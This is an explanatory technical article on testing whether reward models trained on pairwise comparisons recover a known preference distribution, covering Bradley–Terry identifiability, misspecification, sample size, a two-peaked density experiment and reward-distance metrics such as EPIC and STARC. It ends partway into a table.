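# Whether reward models recover a known preference distribution as comparison data grows

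## What a recovery test is and what there is to recover

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that scores the outputs of another system. It is trained on records of which of two outputs someone preferred. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adapts a language model to people's preferences after its initial training on large amounts of text. The developer collects comparisons, fits the reward model to them, and adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. Errors in the scores therefore carry over into the language model's behaviour.

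Nobody can look up human annotators' true preferences to check whether a reward model's scores match them, so a recovery test uses simulated annotators instead. A researcher chooses a set of preferences, simulates the comparisons that an annotator with those preferences would make, fits a reward model to the comparisons, and checks the model against the chosen preferences. Researchers mostly want to know whether the fitted model gets closer to those preferences as the number of comparisons grows, how fast it does so, and whether it could have done so at all.

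### From comparisons to scores

Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on the answers of many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources. The label marks GPT-4's answer as preferred. To build a reward model from such records, developers often take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number.

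Some rule has to connect the scores to the labels. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, also called the Luce choice rule, under which output A beats output B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large lead gives a probability near one. Because the choice is probabilistic, an annotator with perfectly stable preferences will still sometimes pick the lower-scored output. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons in the dataset, to find the scores that make the recorded labels most probable.

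If outputs A, B and C have made-up scores of 1.5, 0.5 and −1, then A beats B with probability σ(1) = 0.73, B beats C with probability σ(1.5) = 0.82, and A beats C with probability σ(2.5) = 0.92. If the annotator prefers A to B, that label adds 0.31 to the loss. If the annotator prefers B, the label adds 1.31, and the next training step moves B's score up and A's down.

Adding 10 to every score gives 11.5, 10.5 and 9. The differences are still 1, 1.5 and 2.5, so every probability is unchanged, as is the loss on any dataset. Comparisons determine the differences between scores but not their overall level, which is why Liu and colleagues recommend either normalising the scores or interpreting them only through the comparisons they imply. Multiplying the scores does change the probabilities. If all three double, A beats B with probability 0.88 instead of 0.73, and the discrepancy would be detectable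 in a large enough dataset.

The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) works through a small problem in which an owner keeps or replaces an engine at low or high mileage. The rewards inferred from the optimal behaviour were 0.76 lower than the original rewards at low mileage and 0.10 higher at high mileage, yet every preference probability was unchanged. A researcher comparing fitted scores with true ones therefore has to remove a constant for each prompt before measuring the error. Otherwise the error will include an offset that no comparison could have determined.

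### Three things called a preference distribution

To say that a reward model recovers "the preference distribution" is ambiguous, because the phrase has at least three meanings.

A preference distribution may mean an outcome density, which is a probability distribution over outputs that represents one annotator's preferences. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, call this the annotator's implicit preference distribution. If p is the density, the annotator prefers A to B with probability p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with log p as the score. They proved that if annotators follow this rule and every pair has some chance of appearing, the loss is lowest when e^r is proportional to p. They illustrated the theorem with an invented density with two peaks. The unknown constant doesn't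 matter here, because dividing e^r by its total over all outputs removes it. For the three outputs above, the density is 69% on A, 25% on B and 6% on C.

A preference distribution may also mean a set of choice probabilities, one for each pair of outputs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, argue that comparison data fundamentally encode these probabilities, whatever process produced the data. A hundred outputs make 4,950 pairs, each with its own probability, but the Bradley–Terry model has only 99 free score differences, so it cannot reproduce many sets of choice probabilities, whatever the scores.

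Finally, it may mean a taste distribution, which describes how reward functions vary across people in a population. A single reward function cannot represent this variation, however well it fits.

Recovering one of these objects does not imply recovering another. For example, choice probabilities alone do not determine an outcome density. In *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025) estimate the densities of simulated experts. They write the choice rule with an explicit noise level s, so that A beats B with probability σ((log p(A) − log p(B))/s), and point out that identifying the density exactly requires the right family and level of noise. The three-output example shows how much the recovered density depends on these noise assumptions.

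| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Outcome density if s = 1 | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| Outcome density if s = 2 | 88% | 12% | under 1% |
| Share of all wins, pairs drawn evenly | 55% | 36% | 9% |

Both densities yield exactly the same choice probabilities, so no number of labels can distinguish a careless annotator with strong preferences from a careful one with milder preferences. A recovery test avoids this problem if it fits the model with the same noise level used in the simulation, but the noise level of real annotators is unknown.

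The bottom row of the table shows the distribution of winning outputs, which is easy to confuse with the outcome density. Anyone can calculate it by counting the winners in the data. In the example it is flatter than either density, and it would change if the researcher drew the pairs differently. Mikkola and colleagues distinguish this distribution from the outcome density and prove how they relate when the candidates come from a uniform distribution. At each point, the logarithms of both densities rise in the same direction, but their steepness differs by a factor that varies from point to point.

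Inferring people's tastes from choice probabilities is harder still. Suppose A wins 73% of its comparisons with B. Perhaps everyone picks A 73% of the time, or perhaps 73% of people always pick A and the others always pick B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add the possibility that many people had no preference and chose only because the form required an answer. When choices are anonymous and forced, an even split could come from people who each pick A half the time, from two equal groups that always disagree, or from people who all have no preference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that anonymous preferences do not determine even the population's average reward.

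A lesser kind of success is to rank the outputs correctly but get the distances between them wrong. Scores of 1.5, 1.4 and −9 rank A, B and C correctly, but they imply that A beats B only 52% of the time. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) therefore grades its simulated tests on both the accuracy of the predicted choices and the correlation between the true and fitted distances, which is designed to isolate the distances from the order.

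### How a recovery test runs

Psychologists who model choice behaviour have long used the same procedure, which they call parameter recovery. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* gives the example of a virtual agent with a learning rate of 0.2 and an inverse temperature of 3. Inverse temperature measures how reliably the agent's choices follow its values. The modeller simulates the agent's choices, fits the model to them, and checks whether the estimates are close to 0.2 and 3. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, urge modellers to create such "fake" data as soon as they have an experimental design and a set of candidate models.

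To test a reward model, the researcher first chooses the ground truth, which may be a density, a table of scores or a network with random weights. Pukdee and colleagues generated 16 items, each a list of 128 random numbers, and used a small fixed network to score every item as a response to every other, with scores between −1 and 1. The researcher then chooses a rule for drawing pairs, the simplest being to draw them uniformly. Dumoulin and colleagues note that a common choice in real training is to draw both outputs from the pretrained language model, so outputs it rarely produces rarely appear in comparisons.

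To label each pair, the researcher calculates the choice probability and picks the winner by a random draw with that probability. Pukdee and colleagues instead drew winners and losers from two separate distributions, built so that the logarithm of their ratio equals the true score. The researcher then fits a reward model to the labels as if they came from people, and compares it with the truth. In the 16-item test, the fitted network had the same architecture as the true one, and accuracy was the share of pairs it ordered correctly, averaged over five random seeds.

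Each of these decisions can make the test easier. A perfect answer exists if the fitted network has the same form as the true one, and every output appears often if the pairs are uniform. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods (2017)* notes that researchers usually spend more time on the mechanism that generates the data than on any other part of the design. They have good reason to, because the choice of mechanism can strongly influence the results, and a well-meaning researcher may settle on one that favours a particular method (Sauer, Lange and colleagues, *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data*, 2025).

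A partial remedy is to base the simulation's true parameters on real behaviour. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* starts from parameters fitted to real participants' responses, simulates new responses from those parameters, and tries to recover them. Researchers can do the same with a reward model by fitting it to human comparisons and treating the fitted scores as the truth for a simulation. The simulated annotator then at least roughly resembles real people, although its choices are still generated by whatever rule the researcher specified.

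Recovery tests use simulated data because human comparisons come without the truth about most of what a researcher wants to check. Sauer and colleagues name prediction as the notable exception, since a dataset does contain the outcomes to predict. For reward models, this means predicting labels held back from training, but accuracy on those labels is weaker evidence than it looks. If annotators pick A over B 73% of the time, any model that puts A above B will predict 73% of those labels correctly, whether the fitted difference is 1 or 10. The loss on held-back labels is more informative because it rises when the predicted probability is wrong. But it tests only the choice probabilities of the pairs in the data, and doesn't reveal the noise level or the spread of tastes. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that real datasets generally lack true utilities, which rules out computing their distance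 measure exactly. Real datasets are also finite, so studying what happens as data grow requires a simulation, which can generate as many comparisons as computing time allows.

Some recovery tests are only partly synthetic. In one experiment, Pukdee and colleagues trained on four public preference datasets but took the test labels from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The texts are real and the test has a definite right answer, but that answer comes from a model's scores, so a reward model can agree with it and still disagree with people.

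### Why a test can fail

Suppose that the fitted model does not match the truth. The failure may have one of three causes, and they call for different remedies.

The truth may not have been identifiable, meaning that some other truth would have produced the same data. Rawat likewise describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from observationally equivalent alternatives. Unidentifiable quantities include the constant added to every score, the annotator's noise level and the division of tastes behind an even split. Poor coverage can also prevent identification. If A is compared only with B, and C only with D, no number of these comparisons will place A and C on one scale. Connectivity is how well the compared pairs link the outputs that matter at test time. In all these cases, more data of the same kind will not help, and the researcher needs either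 a different kind of data or an added assumption.

The model may instead be misspecified, meaning that its assumptions about how annotators choose are false of the data. The Bradley–Terry model requires odds to multiply. In the running example the odds are 2.7 to 1 for A over B and 4.5 to 1 for B over C, so they must be about 12 to 1 for A over C. Suppose an annotator instead prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time. No scores can reproduce these choices. If the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting model gives all three outputs the same score and predicts one half for every pair, however many comparisons it is trained on. Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that minimising the cross-entropy loss amounts to minimising the average KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the true and the fitted choice probabilities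 over the pairs in the data. Unlimited data therefore lead to the scores that fit the true probabilities exactly, if such scores exist, and otherwise to the closest available fit. In their simulation the fitted scores approached the same target whether or not the annotators followed the multiplication rule, but the error in the choice probabilities stayed larger for those who did not, so checking only the scores would not have revealed the misspecification.

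Or there may have been too little data. A method is consistent if its estimate approaches the truth as the data grow without limit, but a consistent method can still be very inaccurate at any sample size a developer could collect. Sample complexity is the number of comparisons needed to bring the error below a stated level. It depends heavily on the margin, the difference between the true scores of two outputs. With a margin of 1, the higher-scoring output wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough to put its expected winning rate two standard errors above one half. With a margin of 0.1, it wins 52.5% of the time, and the same confidence takes about 1,600 comparisons. Connectivity also matters. Pukdee and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error in the fitted margins that is inversely proportional to connectivity, so pairs that link the outputs only weakly can identify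 the scores in principle but still need many comparisons to do so accurately.

A simulation by Rawat compares the effects of too little data and a misspecified model. A simulated worker values jobs by wage and amenities, with a weight of 0.6 on the logarithm of the wage and 0.4 on the amenities, and compares pairs of simulated careers according to the Bradley–Terry model. Rawat fitted several models to between 25 and 5,000 comparisons and measured the value of the job-search plan derived from each. A model of the correct form, with only the weight to estimate, reached 99.9% of the best possible value with 25 comparisons, and in a run with 5,000 it estimated the wage weight at 0.597. A neural network with some 1,200 parameters needed 5,000 comparisons to reach 99.9%. A model that treated all jobs as equal in amenities stayed at 91% however many comparisons it was fitted to.

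A test at one small sample size could not have distinguished the last two cases, because both models fall short there. Only testing with increasingly large samples shows which shortfall is temporary. The 91% figure also understates the failure. In a check at 5,000 comparisons, the misspecified model's plan agreed with the best plan in only half of the possible situations, so how serious the failure appears depends on the measure.

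If the error plateaus as data grows, the cause could be either misspecification or a lack of identifiability, because more data cannot remove the error in either case. The choice probabilities help to distinguish the two. If the fitted probabilities converge on the true ones for the pairs in the data but the density or the tastes remain wrong, the data cannot identify them. If the fitted probabilities level off before reaching the true ones, the model is misspecified, or sometimes training stopped before finding the best scores.

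## A two-peaked density learned from 32,768 comparisons

In 2023 Dumoulin and colleagues ran a recovery test that ruled out misspecification and lack of identifiability as causes of failure. Their simulated annotator followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and any pair of outputs could come up for comparison. If the fitted density had missed the true one, the cause could only have been the number of comparisons, the network or its training. The paper also includes a theorem about the ideal case, in which the data are unlimited and training finds the best possible scores.

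### The test

Each output is a single number between −10 and 10. The outcome density is

p(x) = 0.4 · N(−2.5, 0.25) + 0.6 · N(2.5, 1.0),

where N(m, s) is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s that stops at the ends of the interval. The peak at −2.5 is narrow and holds 40% of the probability, while the peak at 2.5 is four times as wide and holds the other 60%. The narrow peak is nevertheless taller, with a density of 0.64 at its top against 0.24 for the broad one. Choosing between −2.5 and 2.5, the annotator picks −2.5 with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.24), or 73%.

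Dumoulin and colleagues drew 2^15, or 32,768, pairs of numbers uniformly from the interval and simulated one choice for each pair. They then trained a network with four hidden layers of 64 units, about 12,700 adjustable weights, to turn a number into a score. They trained it for 8,192 steps with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and lowered the learning rate from 0.0005 to zero. The network learned about the density only from the labels. To turn its scores into a density, the researchers divided e^r, where r is the score, by an approximation of its integral over the interval.

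Most of these comparisons are between two points outside the peaks. If each peak is taken to extend two standard deviations either side of its centre, the narrow one runs from −3 to −2 and the broad one from 0.5 to 4.5. Together they cover a quarter of the interval, so drawing points uniformly splits the pairs as follows.

| Where the two numbers fall | Share of pairs | Expected number | What the choices help to fix |
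|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the narrow peak | 0.25% | 82 | Shape of the narrow peak |
| Both in the broad peak | 4% | 1,311 | Shape of the broad peak |
| One in each peak | 2% | 655 | Relative height of the peaks |
| One in a peak, one outside | 37.5% | 12,288 | Where the peaks are |
| Both outside | 56.25% | 18,432 | Order of the unlikely outputs |

The peaks' relative height depends mainly on the 655 or so pairs with one number in each peak. When the annotator compares the top of a peak with a nearly empty region, the outcome is almost certain, so the label shows that the peak is higher but barely constrains how much higher.

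### The theorem and its proof

The paper's Theorem 1 concerns the average loss over all possible pairs and labels, rather than the loss on a particular dataset. If the annotator follows the Luce choice rule and every pair can appear, this loss reaches its global minimum when e^r is proportional to the density p at every output.

The proof starts with the average cross-entropy loss on a single pair, A and B. This loss is the entropy of the annotator's choice plus the KL divergence between the true choice probability and the model's. The entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is and does not depend on the scores, so training can reduce only the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two probabilities are equal. Setting r = log p makes them equal for every pair, so the lowest possible average divergence is zero, and any scores that achieve it must reproduce the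 annotator's choice probabilities.

Write w(x) for e raised to the score of x. Matching probabilities means that

p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)) = w(A)/(w(A) + w(B)).

Multiplying out gives p(A)w(A) + p(A)w(B) = p(A)w(A) + p(B)w(A). The term p(A)w(A) cancels, which leaves p(A)w(B) = p(B)w(A), or

w(A)/p(A) = w(B)/p(B).

The ratio of w to p is therefore the same at A and B. Since A and B could be any two outputs, the ratio is a constant, c, and w(x) = c · p(x). Taking logs gives the score, r(x) = log p(x) + log c, where log c is the additive constant that comparisons never determine.

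In the appendix, Dumoulin and colleagues state the underlying lemma for injective score functions, which never give two outputs the same score. Their own example breaks this condition, because a density that rises and falls takes the same value on both sides of a peak. The proof never uses the condition, so the lemma still applies to the example.

The proof also works with fewer pairs than the theorem assumes. If the data compare A with B and B with C, the ratio w/p is the same at all three, even if nobody compares A with C. Pukdee and colleagues later dropped the requirement that every pair be possible, but their guarantee covers only the pairs in the data.

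### Reward learning as density estimation

Theorem 1 supports describing preference training as maximum-likelihood estimation of a density, although developers usually describe it as reinforcement learning, in which the reward model supplies a goal and the language model is an agent that learns to achieve it. The annotator has an unknown density over outputs and produces labels from it by a known rule. The reward model predicts the labels by the same rule, and training picks the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Training therefore estimates the density even though the data contain no samples from it. In the words of Dumoulin and colleagues, the reward model "secretly learns the annotator's implicit preference distribution", provided that the annotator follows the Luce choice rule.

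The idea of an implicit preference distribution comes from cognitive science. Sanborn and Griffiths, whose 2007 work the paper cites, used a sampling algorithm that repeatedly proposes an alternative to the current item and has a person choose which to keep. If people choose by the Luce rule, the items kept over a long run are samples from the person's preference distribution. Dumoulin and colleagues make the same assumption about choices, but fit a function to the labels instead of running a chain of choices.

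The two descriptions suggest different uses for the fitted scores. In the two-peaked example, a system that maximised its score would always output −2.5. A system that sampled from the fitted density would produce numbers near −2.5 about 40% of the time and numbers near 2.5 about 60% of the time. In practice, developers usually maximise the score r minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the pretrained model. Dumoulin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the ideal result is a distribution proportional to the pretrained model's density times e^(r/β). With a uniform pretrained model and β = 1, that distribution equals the annotator's density.

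The density interpretation also lets a developer skip the separate reward model by defining the score as the log density of a generative model and training that model directly on the comparisons. Its probabilities already sum to one, so the unknown constant disappears, and at the global minimum of the loss the model equals p. Dumoulin and colleagues call the right choice rule "essentially an empirical question", and other rules can attach a different density to the same labels. They also do not assume that an annotator's implicit distribution is a good one for a language model to sample from.

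### What the theorem takes for granted

The annotator must follow the assumed rule, including its amount of randomness. Without that randomness, the density could not be recovered. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2024), in *Preferential Normalizing Flows*, proved that as an annotator's choices become noiseless, the true density can no longer be distinguished from any increasing transformation of it. An annotator who always picked the number with the higher density would give identical labels for the two-peaked density p and for p squared, because squaring does not change which number has the higher density. Yet the narrow peak holds 40% of the probability under p and 64% under the normalised square. In the 2023 test, the annotator sometimes chose the less likely number, and the frequency of those choices shows how much the densities of the two numbers differ.

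The theorem also places no limit on the shape of the score function, whereas a network of a given size can represent only some shapes. Dumoulin and colleagues tried one architecture for their reward model, with four layers of 64 units. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares networks from 4 to 4,096 units wide and from 3 to 13 layers deep, in simulations with known rewards, 16,384 training comparisons and 50 repetitions. Regret, the reward lost by acting on the fitted scores instead of the true ones, fell as the networks grew, then rose once they became too large for the data, but a wide range of sizes came close to the best result. The simulations involved choices between two actions rather than a density, so they are only indirect evidence that the size of Dumoulin and colleagues' network was not critical.

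Unlimited data is a stronger assumption than it may appear. The 32,768 pairs contain 65,536 numbers, nearly all different, so almost every number appears in only one comparison. An unrestricted score function could therefore fit almost every label, including those where the annotator picked the less likely number, by scoring each winner far above its loser. Its loss on the dataset would be close to zero, lower than that of the true log density, yet e^r would look nothing like p. A smooth network cannot easily fit such a jagged function, so in effect it averages the evidence from neighbouring numbers. Recovery from a finite dataset thus depends on the network's smoothness, which plays no part in Theorem 1.

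Training length matters for the same reason, since repeated passes through the data give a network more opportunity to fit individual labels. The paper's table of settings lists no batch size. The 8,192 steps would be one pass with batches of four, or 8,192 passes if every step used the whole dataset.

Finally, the optimiser has to find the minimum. The loss is bowl-shaped as a function of the scores but not of the network's weights, and Dumoulin and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent may not reach the global minimum even though one exists. In one step of their 2025 method, Mikkola and colleagues fit a network to comparisons with essentially the same loss. They found that the result was sensitive to regularisation, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. A poor setting made it hard to determine the overall scale of the log density and its behaviour in the tails. They used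 far fewer comparisons, typically 2,000 for a two-dimensional density.

### What the paper reports

The evidence for recovery consists of two plots. One overlays the true density and the normalised fitted density, and the curves nearly coincide. The other, in the appendix, shows the log density and the unnormalised scores. Those curves differ by a constant, as they should if r equals log p plus an unknown constant. Dumoulin and colleagues conclude from these plots that it is possible to "approximately recover" the annotator's distribution.

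The paper reports no numerical error for this fit, such as a KL divergence between the two densities or the largest gap between the curves, and it does not mention repeated runs or the number of random seeds. The plots show that the network found both peaks, but not how precisely it did so or whether another draw of 32,768 labels would have given an equally good fit. The researchers released a notebook that reproduces the paper's experiments, so others can rerun the test and measure the error.

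Mikkola and colleagues later repeated each of their density-recovery experiments with ten seeds. They reported the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability would have to move, on average, to turn the fitted density into the true one. For a density shaped like two crescents, the distance averaged 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.09 across runs, so a single run could easily have been a fifth better or worse than the average.

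The paper reports this fit at only one dataset size, 32,768 comparisons. Dumoulin and colleagues describe the result as what happens "in the large-data regime", and they write in the caption of the appendix plot that the reward model "converges" to the unnormalised density, but both statements rest on that one size. The test therefore cannot show how recovery changes as data grows, including whether 3,000 comparisons would have been enough or whether 300,000 would have visibly improved the fit.

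A rough calculation suggests that the size of the dataset matters. If all 655 pairs that join the peaks compared their exact tops, the estimated ratio of the two heights would have a standard error of about 9%, too small to stand out in a plot. A dataset one hundredth as large would contain about seven such pairs, and the estimated ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would make one peak look visibly too tall.

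### The authors' caveats

Dumoulin and colleagues note several differences between their test and practical preference learning. Their theoretical results hold in the limit of infinite data, and the test used many comparisons for a one-dimensional problem. They also did not account for the labour of collecting labels, which is minimal in a simulation. In their broader impact statement, they call density estimation from comparisons "a very difficult problem", arguably much harder than estimation from samples of the density itself, and add that most applications have little data. Comparisons are harder to learn from because each label carries at most one bit of information about which of two points is more likely, whereas a sample shows directly where probability lies.

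The density is much harder to learn in more dimensions. If the peaks covered a quarter of the range in each of ten dimensions, they would fill about one millionth of the space, and all 65,536 points in a dataset of this size would probably miss them. In their own tests, Mikkola and colleagues drew pairs uniformly for densities of up to four dimensions, but above that they used a bell-shaped distribution centred on the target. With uniform sampling, both points would too often have landed where the density was low, and the density could not have been learned well.

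The paper's language-model experiment is a more extreme case. It uses 32,768 comparisons, a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and sequences of up to 50 tokens, which allows about 10^224 sequences of the maximum length. Dumoulin and colleagues find it interesting that preference training steers language models reasonably well despite this, and they offer two possible explanations. Natural language may occupy a much smaller region of this space, which a pretrained model explores efficiently. Alternatively, the comparisons may be far too few to recover the density but still enough to push the model in the right direction, given careful regularisation. If the second explanation is right, a language model's improvement after preference training is not evidence that the training recovered the annotators' density.

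As a final caveat, Dumoulin and colleagues note that they drew all the pairs before training began, whereas developers often alternate between training the model and collecting comparisons of its latest outputs. This difference could have a large effect on the two-peaked example. If the pairs came from the true density instead of a uniform distribution, about 44% would include a number from each peak, compared with 2% in the test. Pairs from a partly trained model would bring some of that benefit if the model had already found both peaks. If it had missed one, it would seldom generate numbers there, and later comparisons would do little to correct the mistake. Dumoulin and colleagues leave open whether a fixed set of pairs is preferable, and whether choosing pairs actively could reduce the number of labels needed.

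Dumoulin and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, after posting it in November 2023. Later work has addressed sample size directly. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* proves an upper bound on a neural reward model's error. The bound shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, provided the data cover the possible pairs well enough. Pukdee and colleagues measured the error in simulation at six dataset sizes between 128 and 131,072 comparisons, including 32,768.

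## What matching curves show and which checks show more

The evidence from the two-peaked test is two plots in which the fitted curve nearly matches the true one. How strong this evidence is depends on which errors would have prevented the match. Because the true density has a formula, a reader can deliberately introduce an error, calculate how the plot would change, and see which numerical checks would catch it.

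### Errors in the tails

The left end of the interval, x = −10, lies 12.5 standard deviations from the centre of the broad peak. The log density there is

ln(0.6/√(2π)) − 12.5²/2 = −1.4 − 78.1 ≈ −79.6.

The narrow peak is 30 of its own standard deviations from −10 and adds practically nothing there, so the density at −10 is about 3 × 10^−35.

Suppose the fitted score at −10 is 10 units too high. The fitted density there is then e^10, or about 22,000, times too high, but still only 6 × 10^−31. The narrow peak is 0.64 high, so the plot looks the same. Even an error of 70 units would raise the curve by only 0.00007. A score that is too low at −10 would not visibly change the plot, however large the error.

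The error would show in predicted choices. If the scores are 10 units too high everywhere between −10 and −9, the model predicts that −9.5 beats −8.5 in 18% of comparisons, while the true annotator picks −9.5 about once in 100,000. This does no harm to a system that samples from the fitted density, because it will never produce either number, but it matters once the better outputs are unavailable. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. The system chooses correctly while A is available, but chooses C over B when it isn't.

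The appendix plot by Dumoulin and colleagues shows unnormalised scores on a log scale. A 10-unit error would take up about an eighth of the plot's height, but small errors are hard to see because the vertical axis has to span about 79 units to show the whole curve. If the narrow peak held 49% of the probability instead of 40%, its score relative to the broad peak would be wrong by 0.37, which is less than half a millimetre on a plot eight centimetres tall. The same error would make the narrow peak 22% too tall on the density plot, so the two plots together rule out more errors than either does alone.

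### How precisely the data fix the peaks

The weights of the peaks depend mainly on the roughly 655 pairs, 2% of the total, that have one number in each peak. These pairs would give the most precision if the shape of each peak were already known and only the offset between the peaks' scores had to be estimated. In that case, a label with winning probability P carries information P(1 − P) about the offset. This is 0.198 at the two exact tops, where P is 0.73, and averages 0.184 over all positions within the two peaks. The 655 labels together carry 655 × 0.184 ≈ 121, which gives a standard error of 1/√121 ≈ 0.091.

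The true log odds of the narrow peak are ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405. One standard error either side gives −0.496 and −0.314, which correspond to probability shares of 38% and 42%. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

| Comparisons | Pairs joining the peaks | Standard error of the offset | Narrow peak's share, ±1 standard error | ±2 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 41 | 0.364 | 32–49% | 24–58% |
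| 32,768 | 655 | 0.091 | 38–42% | 36–44% |
| 524,288 | 10,486 | 0.023 | 39–41% | 39–41% |

These ranges are approximate. Pairs on the lower slopes of the peaks also carry some information, which would narrow the ranges, but a network has to learn the peaks' shapes from the same data, which would widen them.

At 32,768 comparisons, a typical error makes the narrow peak about 5% too tall and the broad one 4% too low. A reader might not notice errors this small in two thin overlapping curves. The match in the published plot is therefore good evidence that the narrow peak's share is near 40%, but not that it is 40% to the nearest percentage point.

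### Other limits of a visual match

A single run can match by luck. With 2,048 comparisons, the estimated offset would still fall within 0.091 of the truth in about one run in five. A researcher who ran this smaller test once could therefore publish a plot as good as a typical one from the larger test, and a reader could not tell the difference.

A researcher plotting a density over single numbers has little to choose beyond the scale. But text has no natural axis, so the researcher has to pick a summary, such as sentence length, and a match holds only for that summary. Suppose half the answers an annotator likes are polite and correct, and the other half are rude and wrong. A fitted model might instead put half its probability on polite, wrong answers and half on rude, correct ones. Separate bar charts of politeness and correctness would match perfectly, although the model never produces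 an answer the annotator likes.

A match also depends on assumptions that the simulation and the fit share, such as the annotator's noise level. With human labels, the noise level is unknown, so the researchers could not determine from the same fit whether the narrow peak held 40% or 64% of the annotator's density.

### Measuring the error of one fit

The KL divergence from the true density p to the fitted density q is the average of log(p/q) over outputs drawn from p. It weights errors by the true density, so it misses errors in the tails, as the density plot does. It also depends on which density the average is taken over. If a fit has the broad peak but not the narrow one, its divergence from the truth is 4.7 when averaged over p but only 0.51 when averaged over q, because outputs drawn from q almost never fall where q is wrong. When each output is a single number, a researcher can calculate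 the divergence on a grid, but for text the fitted density requires a sum over every possible sequence, so the researcher has to estimate the divergence.

The score error is a more direct measure. To compute it, the researcher subtracts the true log density from the fitted score, removes the average difference, and takes the root mean square of the remainder. The result depends on which outputs are used. Evenly spaced outputs come mostly from the tails, while outputs sampled from p come mostly from around its peaks. With outputs sampled from p and small errors, half the squared score error is approximately the KL divergence.

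Calibration is another check on predicted choices. Among new pairs where the model gives the first output a 70% chance of winning, that output should win about 70% of the time. This check detects a model that is too confident or too cautious, but not one that fails to distinguish between pairs. For the earlier annotator with circular preferences, the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts 50% for every pair, although the true probabilities are 73% or 27%. If the order within each pair is random, the first output wins half the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated but wrong by 23 percentage points on every pair. In a simulation, the researcher can detect this error by comparing each pair's predicted probability with the true one. Even then, an average over uniform pairs gives comparisons between peaks a weight of only 2%, so their error is worth reporting separately.

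### Distances between reward functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed distances that measure how much a learned reward differs from the true one. The usual alternative is to train a system on the learned reward and score it with the true one. Gleave and colleagues object that a bad score may only mean that training failed, and that the learned reward may have errors that would matter in another environment despite a good score. Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares the reward functions directly.

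EPIC first removes differences that cannot change the best behaviour. These include added constants and "potential shaping", in which a system gains a bonus on entering a state and loses it again on leaving. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations, the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 when they are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are exactly opposite. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that when a reward depends only on the state reached, EPIC's first step only subtracts a constant, so the distance is a simple function of the correlation. The same holds for a score on single outputs.

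Gleave and colleagues used EPIC in what amounts to a recovery test. In a simulated maze with a known reward, they trained reward models on synthetic data, including one on comparisons between paths. That model's EPIC distance from the true reward was between 0.06 and 0.10, depending on the coverage distribution. Systems trained on it averaged −5.57 on the true reward, close to the −5.19 averaged by systems trained on the true reward itself. Two models trained on demonstrations had distances between 0.40 and 0.93, and systems trained on them earned about −27 and −31.

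They also built a reward called Mirage to defeat the method. It equals the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured over the paths of an expert, who never goes to that spot, but 0.40 when measured over a mixture of expert and random paths. Systems trained on Mirage scored about −30.

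Gleave and colleagues had proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the true reward lost by following the learned one, provided the coverage distribution includes the situations that matter. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out that this limit is relative to the overall size of the reward function, when the relevant scale is the gap between the best and worst results a system could achieve. They define a family of distances, STARC metrics, that give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, measured on this scale. A STARC distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all possible behaviours in the same order. Across 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, a STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

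Estimating a STARC distance from samples can be hard. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself. The distance should have been 0, but the estimate was about 0.90. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. The order was right, so the estimates could rank reward models, but they could not show that any model had recovered the true reward.

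EPIC and STARC both ignore the scale of the scores, because doubling every score leaves the best behaviour unchanged. But when the target is an outcome density, the reward model should recover the scale too. The table shows the results of several checks on four deliberate errors in the two-peaked example. The score error and the EPIC distance use evenly spaced outputs. In the last column, the true value is 73%.

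| Error in the fit | Density plot | KL divergence | Score error | EPIC distance | Chance that −2.5 beats 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
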